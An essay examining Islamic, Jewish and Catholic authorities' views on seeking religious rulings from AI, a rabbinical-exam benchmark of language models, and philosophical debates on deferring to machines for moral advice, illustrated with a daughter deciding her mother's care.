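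In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, describes a husband who asks an AI system whether he or his wife is in the right, and a teenager who takes a personal problem to a chatbot before speaking to a parent. Ayyad warns that a reply may declare a marriage invalid, a divorce effective or a family decision obligatory, and that the user may act on it immediately. A request for a ruling may come after years of hurt and money trouble, and the couple may need mediation before any ruling would help.

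He cites a verse of the Quran that tells people who fear a breach between spouses to appoint one arbiter from the husband's family and one from the wife's. This is probably his best argument, because it concerns procedure as well as intelligence. The husband gives the system only his own side. However intelligent the system is, it has not heard from his wife, who may have a claim on him that he doesn't mention, or may be willing to forgive him.

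Ayyad thinks Muslims can use AI to find sources, learn basic concepts, compare scholars' opinions, get past a language barrier and work out what to ask a scholar. In his view, a teenager who asks a chatbot a religious question is not necessarily doing wrong, but on a serious matter she should then consult a qualified person.

Jordan's Iftaa' Department published al-Sharif's article on its website in April 2026. It is a researcher's article rather than a formal fatwa, and mostly covers what muftis may do with AI. Al-Sharif allows them to use it to gather jurists' opinions, index evidence, identify exactly what jurists disagree about in recurring cases, archive past fatwas and support the work of fatwa institutions. He says a mufti must review all of its output and tell the questioner that it was only a tool. The mufti may not delegate the fatwa to a machine or pass on a ruling whose context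 and effect he doesn't understand. On major new problems, al-Sharif says muftis should use AI only to understand the facts.

In al-Sharif's view, the whole religious responsibility stays with the mufti, and that would hold however good the software became. He also claims that AI cannot tell a weaker legal opinion from a stronger one, which researchers can test, unlike the first claim. The best models in the inheritance tests usually identified the right heirs, which they could not have done without often picking the view that jurists prefer.

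### Dubai's short experiment

At least one government has tried to automate fatwas. According to Pimentel's *Chat GPMufti*, Dubai's Islamic Affairs and Charitable Activities Department set up a programme called Virtual Ifta in 2019 to experiment with AI-generated fatwas. The government ended it within two years, as it turned to business uses of AI. Pimentel mentions no religious ruling against the programme and no scandal over a wrong answer, so its closure is poor evidence of whether such a service can work or whether believers would accept one.

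Egypt announced an AI-enhanced fatwa system in January 2020. According to Pimentel, the government's interest in AI worsened an existing quarrel with religious leaders about state interference in their work. The minister of religious endowments later said he had tried writing a sermon with AI and would give it eight out of ten, and the cabinet's media centre had to deny that machines would replace the imams who write Friday sermons. In Iran, the Qom Seminary, the largest Shia institution in the world, partnered with an AI research centre, and religious leaders there describe the technology as one more tool.

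The Egyptian dispute suggests another reason for scholars to be wary. A ministry that runs a fatwa system can change the system's answers for everyone at once, which is much harder to do with thousands of independent muftis.

### Four tasks for a rabbi

In a lesson on AI reported by Israel National News, Rabbi Aharon Harel, head of the Moriah Yeshiva in Israel, divided halakhic decision-making into four tasks: providing information, deciding between opinions, applying the law and developing new rulings. The table gives his view of each task, with examples added from the daughter's case.

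| Task | Example | Harel's view of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Providing information | Finding what Maimonides wrote about confused parents, and who objected | Useful if someone checks the sources in the books |
| Deciding between opinions | Choosing between Maimonides and Abraham ben David | AI should not decide |
| Applying the law | Judging whether this daughter can no longer bear it | AI can start the discussion but not make the ruling |
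| Developing new rulings | Judging whether a camera and a care robot can count as "others" | AI can start the discussion but not make the ruling |

Harel tries something with AI almost every day, he says, "because it gets half the things right". It has also referred him to nonexistent responsa (written answers by rabbis), with believable book titles. In the week of the lesson, he had a question he could not find discussed in the *Shulchan Aruch*, the sixteenth-century code of Jewish law. AI gave him a useful first direction. He then studied the earlier and later authorities himself and consulted another rabbi.

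Rabbi Daniel Mann of Eretz Hemdah, an institute in Jerusalem that trains rabbis and judges, writes in *AI for Halacha* (2026) that a person who has forgotten a clear rule, or cannot connect obvious points, needs information rather than a ruling. People have always taken such questions to a knowledgeable friend, and Mann expects that they will be able to trust a future AI with them too. In his view, a new question, or one with conflicting factors or personal sensitivities, needs a ruling from a human scholar.

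Mann tested this by asking three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods that have one correct answer. On the foods that rabbis disagree about, the models gave different answers, some more accurate than others. The test was tiny, but the result fits his broader impression that a model may quote a source that doesn't exist, answer a similar question instead of the one he asked, or rely on a source it interprets correctly without taking into account that most authorities reject it. The last error would be hard for an ordinary user to catch, because the source is real and the model describes it accurately.

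Harel and Mann agree about clear law and about hard cases, but choosing between opinions is less straightforward. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*, a set of sources on an online library of Jewish texts, includes a legal text that defines a ruling as a scholar's decision about an actual case brought before him. The text allows a student who is asked in theory whose opinion the law follows to say what he thinks. By that definition, a chatbot that favours Maimonides in general terms has not ruled on anything. But the daughter is unlikely to ask out of curiosity, and she can phrase her question as one about "a person whose mother has dementia" and apply the theoretical answer to her own case.

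### Whether a machine could ever rule

Harel thinks a deeper difficulty would remain even if AI stopped inventing sources. He expects a halakhic authority to have not only learning and a grasp of real circumstances but also a tradition received from teachers, reverence for Heaven and humility. Israel National News quotes him as saying about the questions people bring him, "I am afraid of saying something incorrect." He considers this fear part of making a ruling, and he does not think a chatbot's apology for a mistake is humility. He also believes that rabbis receive divine help, which the sages of the Talmud prayed for, and he asks what is left of a rabbi's work if the rabbi only passes on a machine's answers.

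Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, who heads the ethics department of the religious-Zionist organisation Tzohar, wrote a column on the subject after someone used AI to create an account for a rabbi who did not exist. NEWSru.co.il's *Rabbi Yuval Cherlow* summarises the column. Cherlow objects to giving a machine human features, and especially spiritual authority, because this blurs the line between a person and a tool. He argues that a ruling requires personal responsibility, moral sense, an understanding of the particular situation and a fear of deciding. He accepts AI as a partner for studying texts, but says that anything it writes about religious law should be labelled as having no authority and checked by a competent rabbi.

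Not all rabbis accept that only a person can rule. In his lesson, Harel discussed two articles from *Techumin*, a journal of Jewish law, one rejecting AI authority and the other examining what the technology might be able to do in future. He said both authors agreed that nobody should rely on AI for rulings now. Srugim's *Techumin Volume 46*, a review of the journal's 2026 volume, describes an argument by Rabbi Yisrael Clark of the Har Etzion yeshiva that AI systems can certainly rule on Jewish law. Clark considers and rejects the factors that supposedly set human rulings apart.

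In the same volume, Rabbi Moshe Greenhut asks whether an AI system could serve as a rabbinical judge or an arbitrator. He considers several legal routes, including the consent of both sides. He concludes that AI cannot replace a judge where Jewish law offers no other route, mainly because a rabbinical court gets its moral authority from the Torah, the public and God.

Clark and Greenhut could both be right. Someone who asks about her own prayers mainly needs an expert answer, whereas a court can impose a decision on someone who doesn't want it. Rabbi Michael Abraham draws a similar line in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*. He compares resistance to AI rulings with the fear of self-driving cars and thinks much of the resistance is psychological. If software becomes expert enough, he sees no reason in principle against relying on it, except in place of a formally authoritative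 institution such as the Sanhedrin, the supreme court of ancient Judaism.

A story in the Talmud seems to count against Abraham's view. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with his colleagues about whether an oven was ritually pure. He called on miracles to prove his point, and finally a voice from heaven declared that he was right. Rabbi Joshua replied with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven," and the majority's view stood. Mann cites this passage to show that the Torah's process for deciding new questions depends on human scholars, whose decision outweighs even a divine omen. A questioner in Abraham's *Halakhic Ruling by AI* adds that because God gave the law to human beings, their sincere understanding prevails even when it isn't the objective truth.

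On this reading, greater accuracy would not help a machine, because the heavenly voice was presumably accurate and the scholars still rejected it. But the story is about an outside authority that tried to overrule scholars who had already decided. It doesn't obviously forbid a rabbi from consulting a program, or a layperson from using one to find out what the scholars decided. It counts most heavily against a machine that rules on questions no scholars have yet decided, a task Harel and Mann also reserve for people.

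It is harder to say how much reverence matters. Fear of misleading someone makes a rabbi look things up again and phone a colleague. If reverence serves only to make rabbis careful, developers could get the same benefit from automatic checks. But Harel seems to mean that reverence is part of what makes an answer a ruling, in which case no test of the answers could settle the matter. *AI and Jewish Law*, by contrast, examines how well ChatGPT handles a novel question once it has the rabbinic sources, and sets aside whether it thinks or only strings words together. A good result might persuade Abraham, but it should not change Harel's view.

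Conservative Judaism, the movement between Orthodoxy and Reform, addressed the subject before chatbots became popular. Its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards voted 18 to 0 in favour of *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019). In *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins summarises his conclusion that machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

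### Conscience in Catholic teaching

Catholic teaching puts more weight on the conscience of the person who has to act. *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture, holds that only a human being is a moral agent and that people remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI. A priest can advise the daughter about her mother, but she has to judge for herself what she ought to do.

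The Catholic reason for caution differs from al-Sharif's because it applies to anyone, not only to a mufti who hands over his office. The daughter could not excuse herself by saying that the chatbot told her to choose the nursing home, and it would make little difference if the chatbot had an excellent record. She could still learn from the chatbot, as she could from a book or a friend.

### A rabbinical exam for language models

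Several of these arguments depend on how much religious law the models know. In 2026 a project called HalachaBench tested this with real questions from the exams that Israel's Chief Rabbinate sets for aspiring rabbis. The fullest account is Berger (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Sat the Rabbinate's Exams*, a report for the Hebrew news site Kipa. The 60 questions came from five papers set in the autumn of 2026, on menstrual purity, marriage, ritual baths, prayer and blessings, and the commandments that apply to the land of Israel. The models had no access to the internet or to books. Each answered every question three times so that the organisers could check whether its answers were consistent. Green Prophet counts 17 models, which makes 3,060 answers.

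| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 |

Most downloadable models did much worse. NEWSru.co.il's *The Authors of HalachaBench on How AI Sat the Rabbi's Exam* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok scored only about 22 or 23. The organisers chose questions that appeared after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The organisers called the top score excellent even by human standards.

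The marking is a serious weakness. The Rabbinate publishes no answer key, so the organisers had Claude Fable 5.1, which came first, write detailed marking guides that listed the medieval authorities' views, the sources and the required ruling. GPT-6 Astra, which came second, marked the answers. According to Berger, no rabbi checked the guides or the answers. If Fable got a point of law wrong in a guide, it would probably make the same mistake in the exam and get full marks for it.

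The organisers had other models review the guides and compared about 2,000 citations in them with Sefaria's library. This should have caught invented sources, but not the mistake Mann warns about, which is relying on a real source that most authorities reject. NEWSru.co.il adds that different systems cross-checked the marks to limit bias. It also reports that an older OpenAI model beat a newer one because its answers were fuller. The scores therefore partly reflect length, and a rabbi's short, correct answer to a worried couple might do badly.

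The models were strongest on prayer and tithes, where the rules are more formal, almost mathematical. They were weakest on family purity and marital intimacy. People may find it easier to type questions about these subjects than to ask a rabbi in person.

Rabbi Avraham Stav found the exam results fascinating but wanted to know how the models would do with access to books and the internet. He remarked that a model, unlike a human rabbi, doesn't need to answer him on the Sabbath, when observant Jews do not use computers. An open-book exam would be closer to how people use the models, and the scores would probably be higher. But an exam states the facts of each case, and much of a rabbi's skill is in finding them out. The organisers call the project an intellectual exercise that cannot support actual rulings.

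Tests on Islamic law also focus on what the texts contain. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) describes one test that covers 13 types of legal reasoning, based on 38 foundational works from seven schools, and another that sorts rulings by the four Sunni schools. A model could do well on both and still give the young man and the old man the same answer.

Two other tests deal with advice rather than law. *FaithfulBench* (2026) has 48 scenarios for Judaism, based on *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century guide to virtue. It does not use a legal code because no single code gives accurate verdicts without the commentaries and responsa around it. Where authorities disagree, the test treats the person's own rabbi as the one to decide. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) covers Christian moral and pastoral questions in English. It acknowledges that its scenarios may differ from what people ask in practice,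 and that models acting as judges may share the blind spots of the models they mark. It measures only the replies, not their effects on people who follow them.

### What better models could fix

Developers can do a lot to prevent invented sources. The technologist Assaf Lecht has built a system that answers only from the books and lectures of one rabbi, Yehoshua Inbal. It retrieves relevant passages, and if it finds none, it says that the subject is not in its sources. Kikar HaShabbat's *A Halakhic Danger in AI?*, an enthusiastic article about the product, promises complete halakhic accuracy. That goes too far, because the system could retrieve a genuine passage about a similar case and apply it wrongly. Restricting it to one rabbi also determines in advance which opinions it follows, although a user who already accepts Inbal's rulings may want that.

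Missing context is partly fixable too, since a chatbot can ask the fasting man whether he trusts himself, or ask the daughter how she has been sleeping. Human scholars often work with no more than this. Mann answers readers' questions in a printed column, and Dar al-Ifta publishes replies to people its muftis may never have met. But a questioner may not know which facts matter, or may leave out the embarrassing ones. A more capable model would probably get better at noticing such gaps, but when a husband asks about his wife, it would still have only his account.

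The objection about accountability is different because it concerns who answers for a mistake. A mufti who misleads someone believes he answers to God, and he also answers to a community that can stop asking him. Making the model more accurate does not make it answerable in these ways. But a person can take responsibility for the model's work, as al-Sharif requires when he tells the mufti to review every output. The fatwa is then the mufti's, and the objection no longer applies unless he is so busy, or so impressed by the machine, that he signs without reading.

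Engineers also cannot give a program the standing to issue religious rulings. If a mufti must be a Muslim and a rabbinical court must draw its authority from the Torah and the public, only the religious community could change those requirements, by reinterpreting its own law. Clark's and Abraham's arguments show that some rabbis are willing to do this for individual questions. Ayyad is unwilling because he treats a fatwa as a trust that belongs to people qualified to carry it.

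These objections don't imply that the machine's answer is false. If a chatbot correctly reports what Maimonides wrote, the daughter has learned something true about her duty, even though she has not received a ruling. That may be all she needs if the point is settled. If it is disputed, a rabbi, unlike the chatbot, could give her a decision she can rely on and somebody to go back to if her mother gets worse.

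### Scholars' assistants, and people without a scholar

Nearly all of these authorities welcome AI as an aid to scholars. Ayyad (2025), in *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, expects it to give muftis quick access to databases of Islamic law, sort large amounts of scholarly writing and detect extremist material online. He wrote after a Cairo conference of scholars and officials from more than a hundred countries, which presented a "Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence" to govern the use of AI. Mann compares a good model to an anthology with an automatic index, which can help a scholar find opinions much faster. He thinks this is safe only for someone who checks everything, and notes that people already trust printed anthologies too much.

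People who have no scholar nearby stand to gain more. *Fatwā and AI*, a 2024 review by Shoayb Ahmed, lists access, consistency and the capacity to handle many questions as advantages of chatbots, particularly in remote areas. Lecht's example is someone kept awake at one in the morning by a question when the rabbi isn't available. Ahmed still wants a mufti involved, because a mufti can judge which type of ruling suits the situation.

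The people with the least access to scholars are often the least able to check an answer. Mann calls it "usually highly irresponsible" for non-scholars to get Torah information from AI. In March 2026 the Orthodox Union, a large American Jewish organisation, released an AI app to help people study Torah, but told users not to rely on it for practical law. Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University, who thinks AI should not resolve rabbinic debates, still wondered what purpose releasing it served, according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next*. His concern is reasonable, since someone who reads that a food is permitted is quite likely to eat it despite the warning.

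The danger of asking a chatbot for a ruling depends on the question. A traveller who has forgotten which blessing to say over an apple risks very little, and the answer will almost certainly be right. A woman who asks whether her husband's angry message has divorced her could lose her marriage over a wrong answer, so she should wait for a scholar if she can. Questions like the fasting man's fall in between. If no mufti lived within a day's journey, a chatbot could tell him that scholars consider whether he can control himself, which he would know better than a mufti would.

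## Philosophical arguments on whether a person may defer to a machine

Religious traditions often expect believers to accept a scholar's ruling on trust, but philosophers disagree about whether people may treat moral advice in general that way. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), Howell imagines an app that answers any moral question correctly, and compares it with Google Maps. Hardly anyone minds depending on a phone to find a restaurant, but many people feel that something is wrong with typing in a moral question and simply believing the answer. Howell thinks this feeling would remain even if everyone knew the app was reliable.

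### Kinds of deference

Howell defines deferring as holding a belief because someone else holds it. Someone who asks for advice and is persuaded by the reasons given has not deferred. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) explains that a person can also partly defer and partly be persuaded. You might decide against buying an expensive mountain bike partly because a friend points out that your route to work is flat, and partly because you trust the friend.

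If the woman whose mother has dementia takes a chatbot's word that moving house can unsettle people with the illness, she defers only about a fact, and Howell sees little wrong with that. She could also ask the chatbot what follows from values she already has. Howell's example is a man who asks a priest whether to lie to his own parents when they ask if they were good parents. The man believes in honesty and in honouring his father and mother, and he uses the priest as a "moral calculator" to find out which matters more here. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, especially if the man doesn't know how the priest reached the answer. Howell is most troubled by people who adopt a new value only because an adviser tells them to. The daughter would do this if she came to believe she owed her mother something special only because the chatbot said so.

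### Why following a better judge can be right

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is no general problem with taking someone's word on moral questions. In one example, an engaged couple ask a friend whose judgment they trust whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents, who are richer than the bride's, to pay more towards the wedding. In another, a journalist leaving for a conflict zone asks a trusted friend whether evading her family's questions about the trip would amount to lying. Nothing seems wrong with asking in either case.

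The couple would save money if asking were fair, so they have reason to doubt their own judgment. Thinking longer might only give them time to talk themselves into believing it is fair. Sliwa adds that noticing unfairness may be a skill, like reading X-rays, and that some people have had more practice.

She thinks that in the examples that make moral deference look bad, something other than the deference is at fault. A man beside a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. It is shocking that he has to ask, but since he doesn't know, he should ask. Another person decides that eating meat is wrong because one friend says so. Thoughtful people disagree about meat, so one friend's opinion is weak evidence, just as one expert's opinion would be if experts disagreed about whether a painting was a Monet. A woman who consults her mother about every hard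 decision so that she can blame her mother later is trying to avoid responsibility.

The daughter's question resembles both the good and the bad cases. She wants to keep her spare room and feels guilty about it, so an outside view could help. But people disagree about what grown children owe, and she would need some reason to think that this adviser had the right answer. Howell suggests that one can get such a reason by checking an adviser on questions one can judge for oneself, then trust it on others. She would need to check it on questions close to her own, because a model that is good on honesty could still be poor on family loyalty.

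*A defense of moral deference* (David Enoch, 2014) argues that deferring to a moral expert can be a duty, and even admirable. According to the abstract of *Moral Deference*, the argument is that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the daughter is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions like hers, the machine is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of cases. The machine is right in 27 of those 34 percentage points, so if she followed her own judgment whenever they disagreed, she would be wrong about 79% of the time.

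If a daughter chose the wrong nursing home because she wanted to think for herself, her mother would suffer much of the harm, and it would be strange to offer the mother that reason. Still, Enoch's duty holds only when other things are equal, and critics of deference think that a person who defers loses something important.

In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich (2011) makes the far more extreme proposal that humanity should build morally superior machines and then bring about its own extinction. He argues that people are morally required to become better, but that evolution has limited how good they can get. Someone could accept his low opinion of human morality and conclude only that people should hand their moral decisions over to morally superior machines.

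Even that conclusion requires explaining what makes the machines better. Dietrich lists a strong preference for kin among the inherited causes of wrongdoing, and illustrates it with the increased risk of abuse for children who have a stepfather. This example of harm to a child who is not the man's own does not show that a daughter does wrong when she puts her mother first. If engineers removed all preference for kin from a machine, it might give Godwin's answer about whom to save from the fire, and most people would then doubt its advice about families.

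### Knowing the answer without understanding it

Alison Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by trusting someone else. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she argues that they usually don't gain moral understanding this way, which she describes as a set of abilities. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the daughter that she need not take her mother in. To understand why, the daughter must be able to follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She must also be able to work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, in this case and in similar ones.

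If her father-in-law falls ill next year, she can't work out what she owes him from a verdict about her mother that came without reasons. Hills thinks people develop these abilities mainly through practice, as they learn to swim, so an adviser can't just give them to someone.

She also thinks understanding affects the moral worth of people's actions. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Howell objects that someone can learn from a priest that lying is wrong and afterwards tell the truth for that reason, without thinking about the priest. This seems correct, but it helps most with simple rules like "lying is wrong", which contains much more of the reason for acting than "You need not take her in" does.

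*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that someone who doesn't know the answer has no understanding of it to lose. Being told may even make it easier to work out why the answer is right. This is a good defence of asking once, but a weaker one of asking every week for years, since the daughter might then never practise working out answers herself.

Hills says some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and follow that advice, than to work things out alone. She compares them to someone who can't stop after one glass of wine and so shouldn't try to copy a temperate person. By that standard, an exhausted daughter could reasonably follow a reliable machine tonight and try to understand its answer later.

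Hills mainly discusses what she calls pure moral testimony, a verdict without reasons, but chatbots usually give reasons. Howell uses an invented character, Sam, to suggest that reasons may not be enough. Sam has written one dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it, so he can explain either side's verdict on almost anything. He asks the app which theory is true and accepts its answer. He now has all the abilities Hills describes, yet something seems to be missing. Ursula, another of Howell's characters, is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and has the feelings the situation calls for. Howell admires her more than the people who defer.

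He concludes that deference is troubling because it leaves a belief cut off from the rest of a person's character. The daughter might learn from the app that she ought to visit on Sundays, and go, without wanting to see her mother or noticing when her mother is lonely. Hills replies that a person's own intuitions can be just as isolated. Someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. Trusting a good adviser could also be a first step, with the feelings and other beliefs developing later.

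Enoch also accepts that deference seems "fishy", and he attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgment. Guilt and sympathy respond to the particular things that make an act right or wrong, such as a mother's fear of being alone. A verdict that an act is wrong gives those emotions very little to respond to. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that moral deference seems suspicious because deferring to an equal is suspicious. If so, people should stop feeling uneasy about deferring to a machine they know to be a better judge than they are. Howell's app seems to count against this, since he stipulates that it is reliable and still feels uneasy. But it is hard to imagine knowing that about an app, and the unease may come from doubts that Howell asks readers to set aside.

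### Adam's app

Robert Sparrow thinks machines cannot give moral advice the way a wise person can. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

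Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out mortgage payments, and Charles, who follows an engineer's advice about his car. Only Adam seems shallow. If the engineer is wrong, Charles can tell himself he made a sensible choice. But if Adam later thinks his app was wrong, he will feel remorse about his decision, and it won't help that he followed the best advice available.

Sparrow's explanation comes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone competent could do Brian's calculation, because nothing in it depends on who Brian is, but a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. That person's thinking may be deep or shallow, compassionate or sentimental. Gaita counts these qualities as ways of being right or wrong, whereas tiredness only causes mistakes.

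Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. People listen to someone who has faced a similar choice and speaks seriously, and they judge seriousness partly from the speaker's face and tone of voice. Words that are profound when a wise person says them can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life experience and no expressive face, so Sparrow thinks it can at most advise as a book does, by supplying information and ways of looking at a problem.

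The story makes Adam look worse than deference alone would, because he acts quickly and wants the app to have made the decision for him. Sliwa would say he is avoiding responsibility, and he would be doing the same if he had asked an uncle. Suppose instead that he sits with his father for three nights, argues with the app, and finally follows it because he thinks grief is distorting his judgment. The decision would still be his, just as it would be if he followed a friend's advice, which Sparrow considers perfectly acceptable. So Adam has no special reason to avoid machines just because the dilemma is his, and the case against the app has to rest on moral authority.

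Books are a good test of that part of the argument. Suppose the daughter reads a memoir by a woman who looked after her own mother for six years. One passage suggests that anger at bath time may be fear. Another says that the nursing home was the right choice and that the writer never regretted it. Then the daughter finds out that a novelist made it all up.

The passage about bath time is as useful as before, because she can watch her mother and see whether it fits, but the passage about regret is now much less convincing, because nobody lived through what it describes. Sparrow's argument works well for advice like the passage about regret. A chatbot that wrote "you will forgive yourself" would be in the novelist's position, even if it had learned the phrase from people who did forgive themselves.

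Sparrow underrates impersonal advice when he says that theoretical advice from books is too often "mere words". The remark about fear could change how the daughter treats her mother that same evening. An anonymous letter could do this too, even though she would not know the writer's face, voice or life. Who gives the advice matters less when she can check more of it for herself. Sparrow therefore gives her a reason not to trust a chatbot as she would a wise friend, but not a reason to ignore what it points out.

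He also says that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, which would rule out Howell's app. Yet he agrees that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that some people are wiser than others. If so, an adviser's past answers would seem to be at least some evidence of wisdom.

### What only the person owed can do

Some objections apply particularly to duties owed to someone. Stephen Darwall begins *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with a man standing on your sore foot. You could tell him that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it, which is a reason a passer-by could also give him. Or you could demand that he get off. The demand gives him a reason that depends on your authority over him, which a passer-by doesn't share in the same way because the foot is yours.

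An adviser can explain what a person has a right to demand, but only that person can make the demand. If a daughter's app calculates that she owes her mother four visits a week, her mother might still prefer two visits and a seaside holiday. Even if the app is accurate, only her mother can insist on all four visits, waive some of them or forgive her daughter for missing them.

This objection applies to priests and friends as well as to machines. It also leaves room for an outsider's judgment, because a person with the standing to make claims can still be wrong about what she can claim. A mother who demands that her daughter give up her job and never leave the house is asking too much. A third party may see that better than either of them, which is one reason families use mediators. So the daughter may rely on a good adviser to tell her what she owes, as long as she also asks her mother what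 she wants.

A harder problem arises if the mother asks, "Why did you put me here?" Saying that the chatbot said it was all right would be a poor answer, even if the chatbot was correct. Hills values the ability to explain a verdict in one's own words as part of being virtuous. On an account like Darwall's, the daughter may owe that explanation to her mother. This seems a better objection to unexamined deference than the loss to the daughter's own character, because the mother has to live with the unexplained decision. The daughter's brothers might still ask for an explanation if her mother no longer can.

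### One thought too many

In his 1976 essay *Persons, Character and Morality*, Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers thought he needed a moral principle that permitted him to choose her. Williams replied that such a principle gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he would save her simply because she was his wife, without also thinking that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

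Consulting an app could add the same extra thought. Suppose a mother falls ill and her daughter comes to the hospital at once, but only because a chatbot has confirmed that she has a duty to come. Even though the advice was correct and the visit is no different from one made without it, the mother could reasonably be hurt if she found out why her daughter came.

Unlike the man in Williams's example, who has seconds to act, the daughter has weeks to decide where her mother will live. Her teenagers have claims on her too, and she would fail them if she never stopped to think. Asking for advice doesn't always show a lack of love, either. Sliwa's journalist asks her friend what to do because she doesn't want to frighten her family or lie to them. The question matters, because a daughter who asks how to tell her mother about the diagnosis shows concern for her, while one who asks whether she has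 to come at all might not.

Peter Railton suggested another reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). People can act out of love and still be prepared to change if they find they are acting wrongly. The husband can dive in without thinking about permission, though he would hold back if he could reach his wife only by pushing a child under the water. Similarly, the daughter could occasionally ask a machine whether she is neglecting anyone and still visit because she misses her mother. Williams's objection remains strong against someone who consults the machine before every phone call.

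### Proposals for artificial moral advisers

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system used or designed to help people make moral decisions. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed one that works from the user's own values. The user enters the principles that matter to her, and the system gathers the relevant facts and works out what those principles imply, as a priest might, but with more information and without getting tired.

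This largely answers the worry about taking new values from a machine, because the user supplies the values. It does less to answer the worry about understanding, since she could follow the result without seeing how the program reached it. If she gives her career too much weight, the result will reflect that. Her mother's wishes count only to the extent that the daughter's principles give them weight, so this doesn't answer Darwall's objection either.

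Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers thought that such advisers left people too passive. In 2020 they proposed an assistant that would ask the user Socratic questions. Landes and colleagues list this kind of dialogue among the roles ethicists have suggested for AI. The assistant might ask the daughter what she means by "abandoning" her mother, or whether she would accept her own excuse from one of her brothers. It could correct her facts and point out where her reasons don't support her conclusion, but she would reach the conclusion herself.

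Of these proposals, this one answers Hills best, because the user practises the abilities that make up understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* supports the idea by arguing that people can gain moral understanding from others when speaker and listener work together. The daughter could also explain herself better to her mother. But the assistant could still steer her by choosing which inconsistencies to mention. And if the assistant is the better judge, Enoch could ask why it should withhold its verdict while she risks wronging her mother. The proposal also doesn't answer Williams's objection, because it gives her many more thoughts to consider.

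Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg propose a system for people who have little time to decide. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* begins with a surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to choose which patient will get a kidney. He is groggy, can't review the charts, and presumably likes some patients more than others. The system would predict what he would say if he were informed, rational and impartial.

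To build the system, researchers ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and shouldn't matter. They then present pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as a younger patient and one who has waited longer, and people choose one or flip a coin. Machine learning finds the pattern in each person's choices. The researchers also vary how much information people get, to estimate how they would choose if they knew more, and hide features such as race that most people think should not count. A surgeon can be more confident in his choice if the prediction agrees with it and has a reason to reconsider if it doesn't, but he still makes the decision.

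The system's output serves as evidence, which avoids much of the objection to unexamined deference. Its builders also hope people will be able to see which features produced a prediction, which would help with understanding. Because the system models the surgeon's own values, using it doesn't require him to adopt a stranger's values.

Howell raises a difficulty even for deferring to a better-informed version of oneself. He imagines a man with "moral amnesia" who has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd for him to believe it again for that reason alone, even though the opinion was his own. The surgeon would be in a similar position if he believed something only because a better-informed version of himself would believe it.

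Family duties raise another problem. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouritism towards family and friends among the biases to correct. Correcting it is right for a surgeon allocating kidneys, as it was for Debbie and her students, but a daughter who asks what she owes her mother does not want a program that ignores their relationship. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do let people say which features should matter, and the daughter would surely include the relationship. The designers would then have to decide whether her view or their requirement of impartiality came first. A prediction of her ideal judgment also does not include her mother's power to release her from a duty.

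### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have also published rules for how their chatbots should handle moral questions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell models to describe the main views fairly where reasonable people disagree and not to steer users towards an agenda. They also tell models to state clearly that gross violations of human rights are wrong. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them all in one direction could affect a whole society.

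If millions of people deferred to the same model, they would all make the same mistakes, and fewer people would be left who disagreed and might notice them. This objection has no close parallel in the debate about deferring to priests and friends, because a friend's bad advice harms one family.

The rules favour informing people over making recommendations, so they address Hills's concerns about understanding and Howell's about taking on new values. They are less useful to someone who needs a decision quickly, and Sliwa's couple might talk themselves into whichever view on a balanced list saved them money. The rules also leave a lot to interpretation, such as whether reasonable people disagree about a daughter's duty to her mother, or whether the answer becomes clear once she mentions that her mother is alone and not eating. Published rules also state only what a company wants, and a model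 may not follow them.

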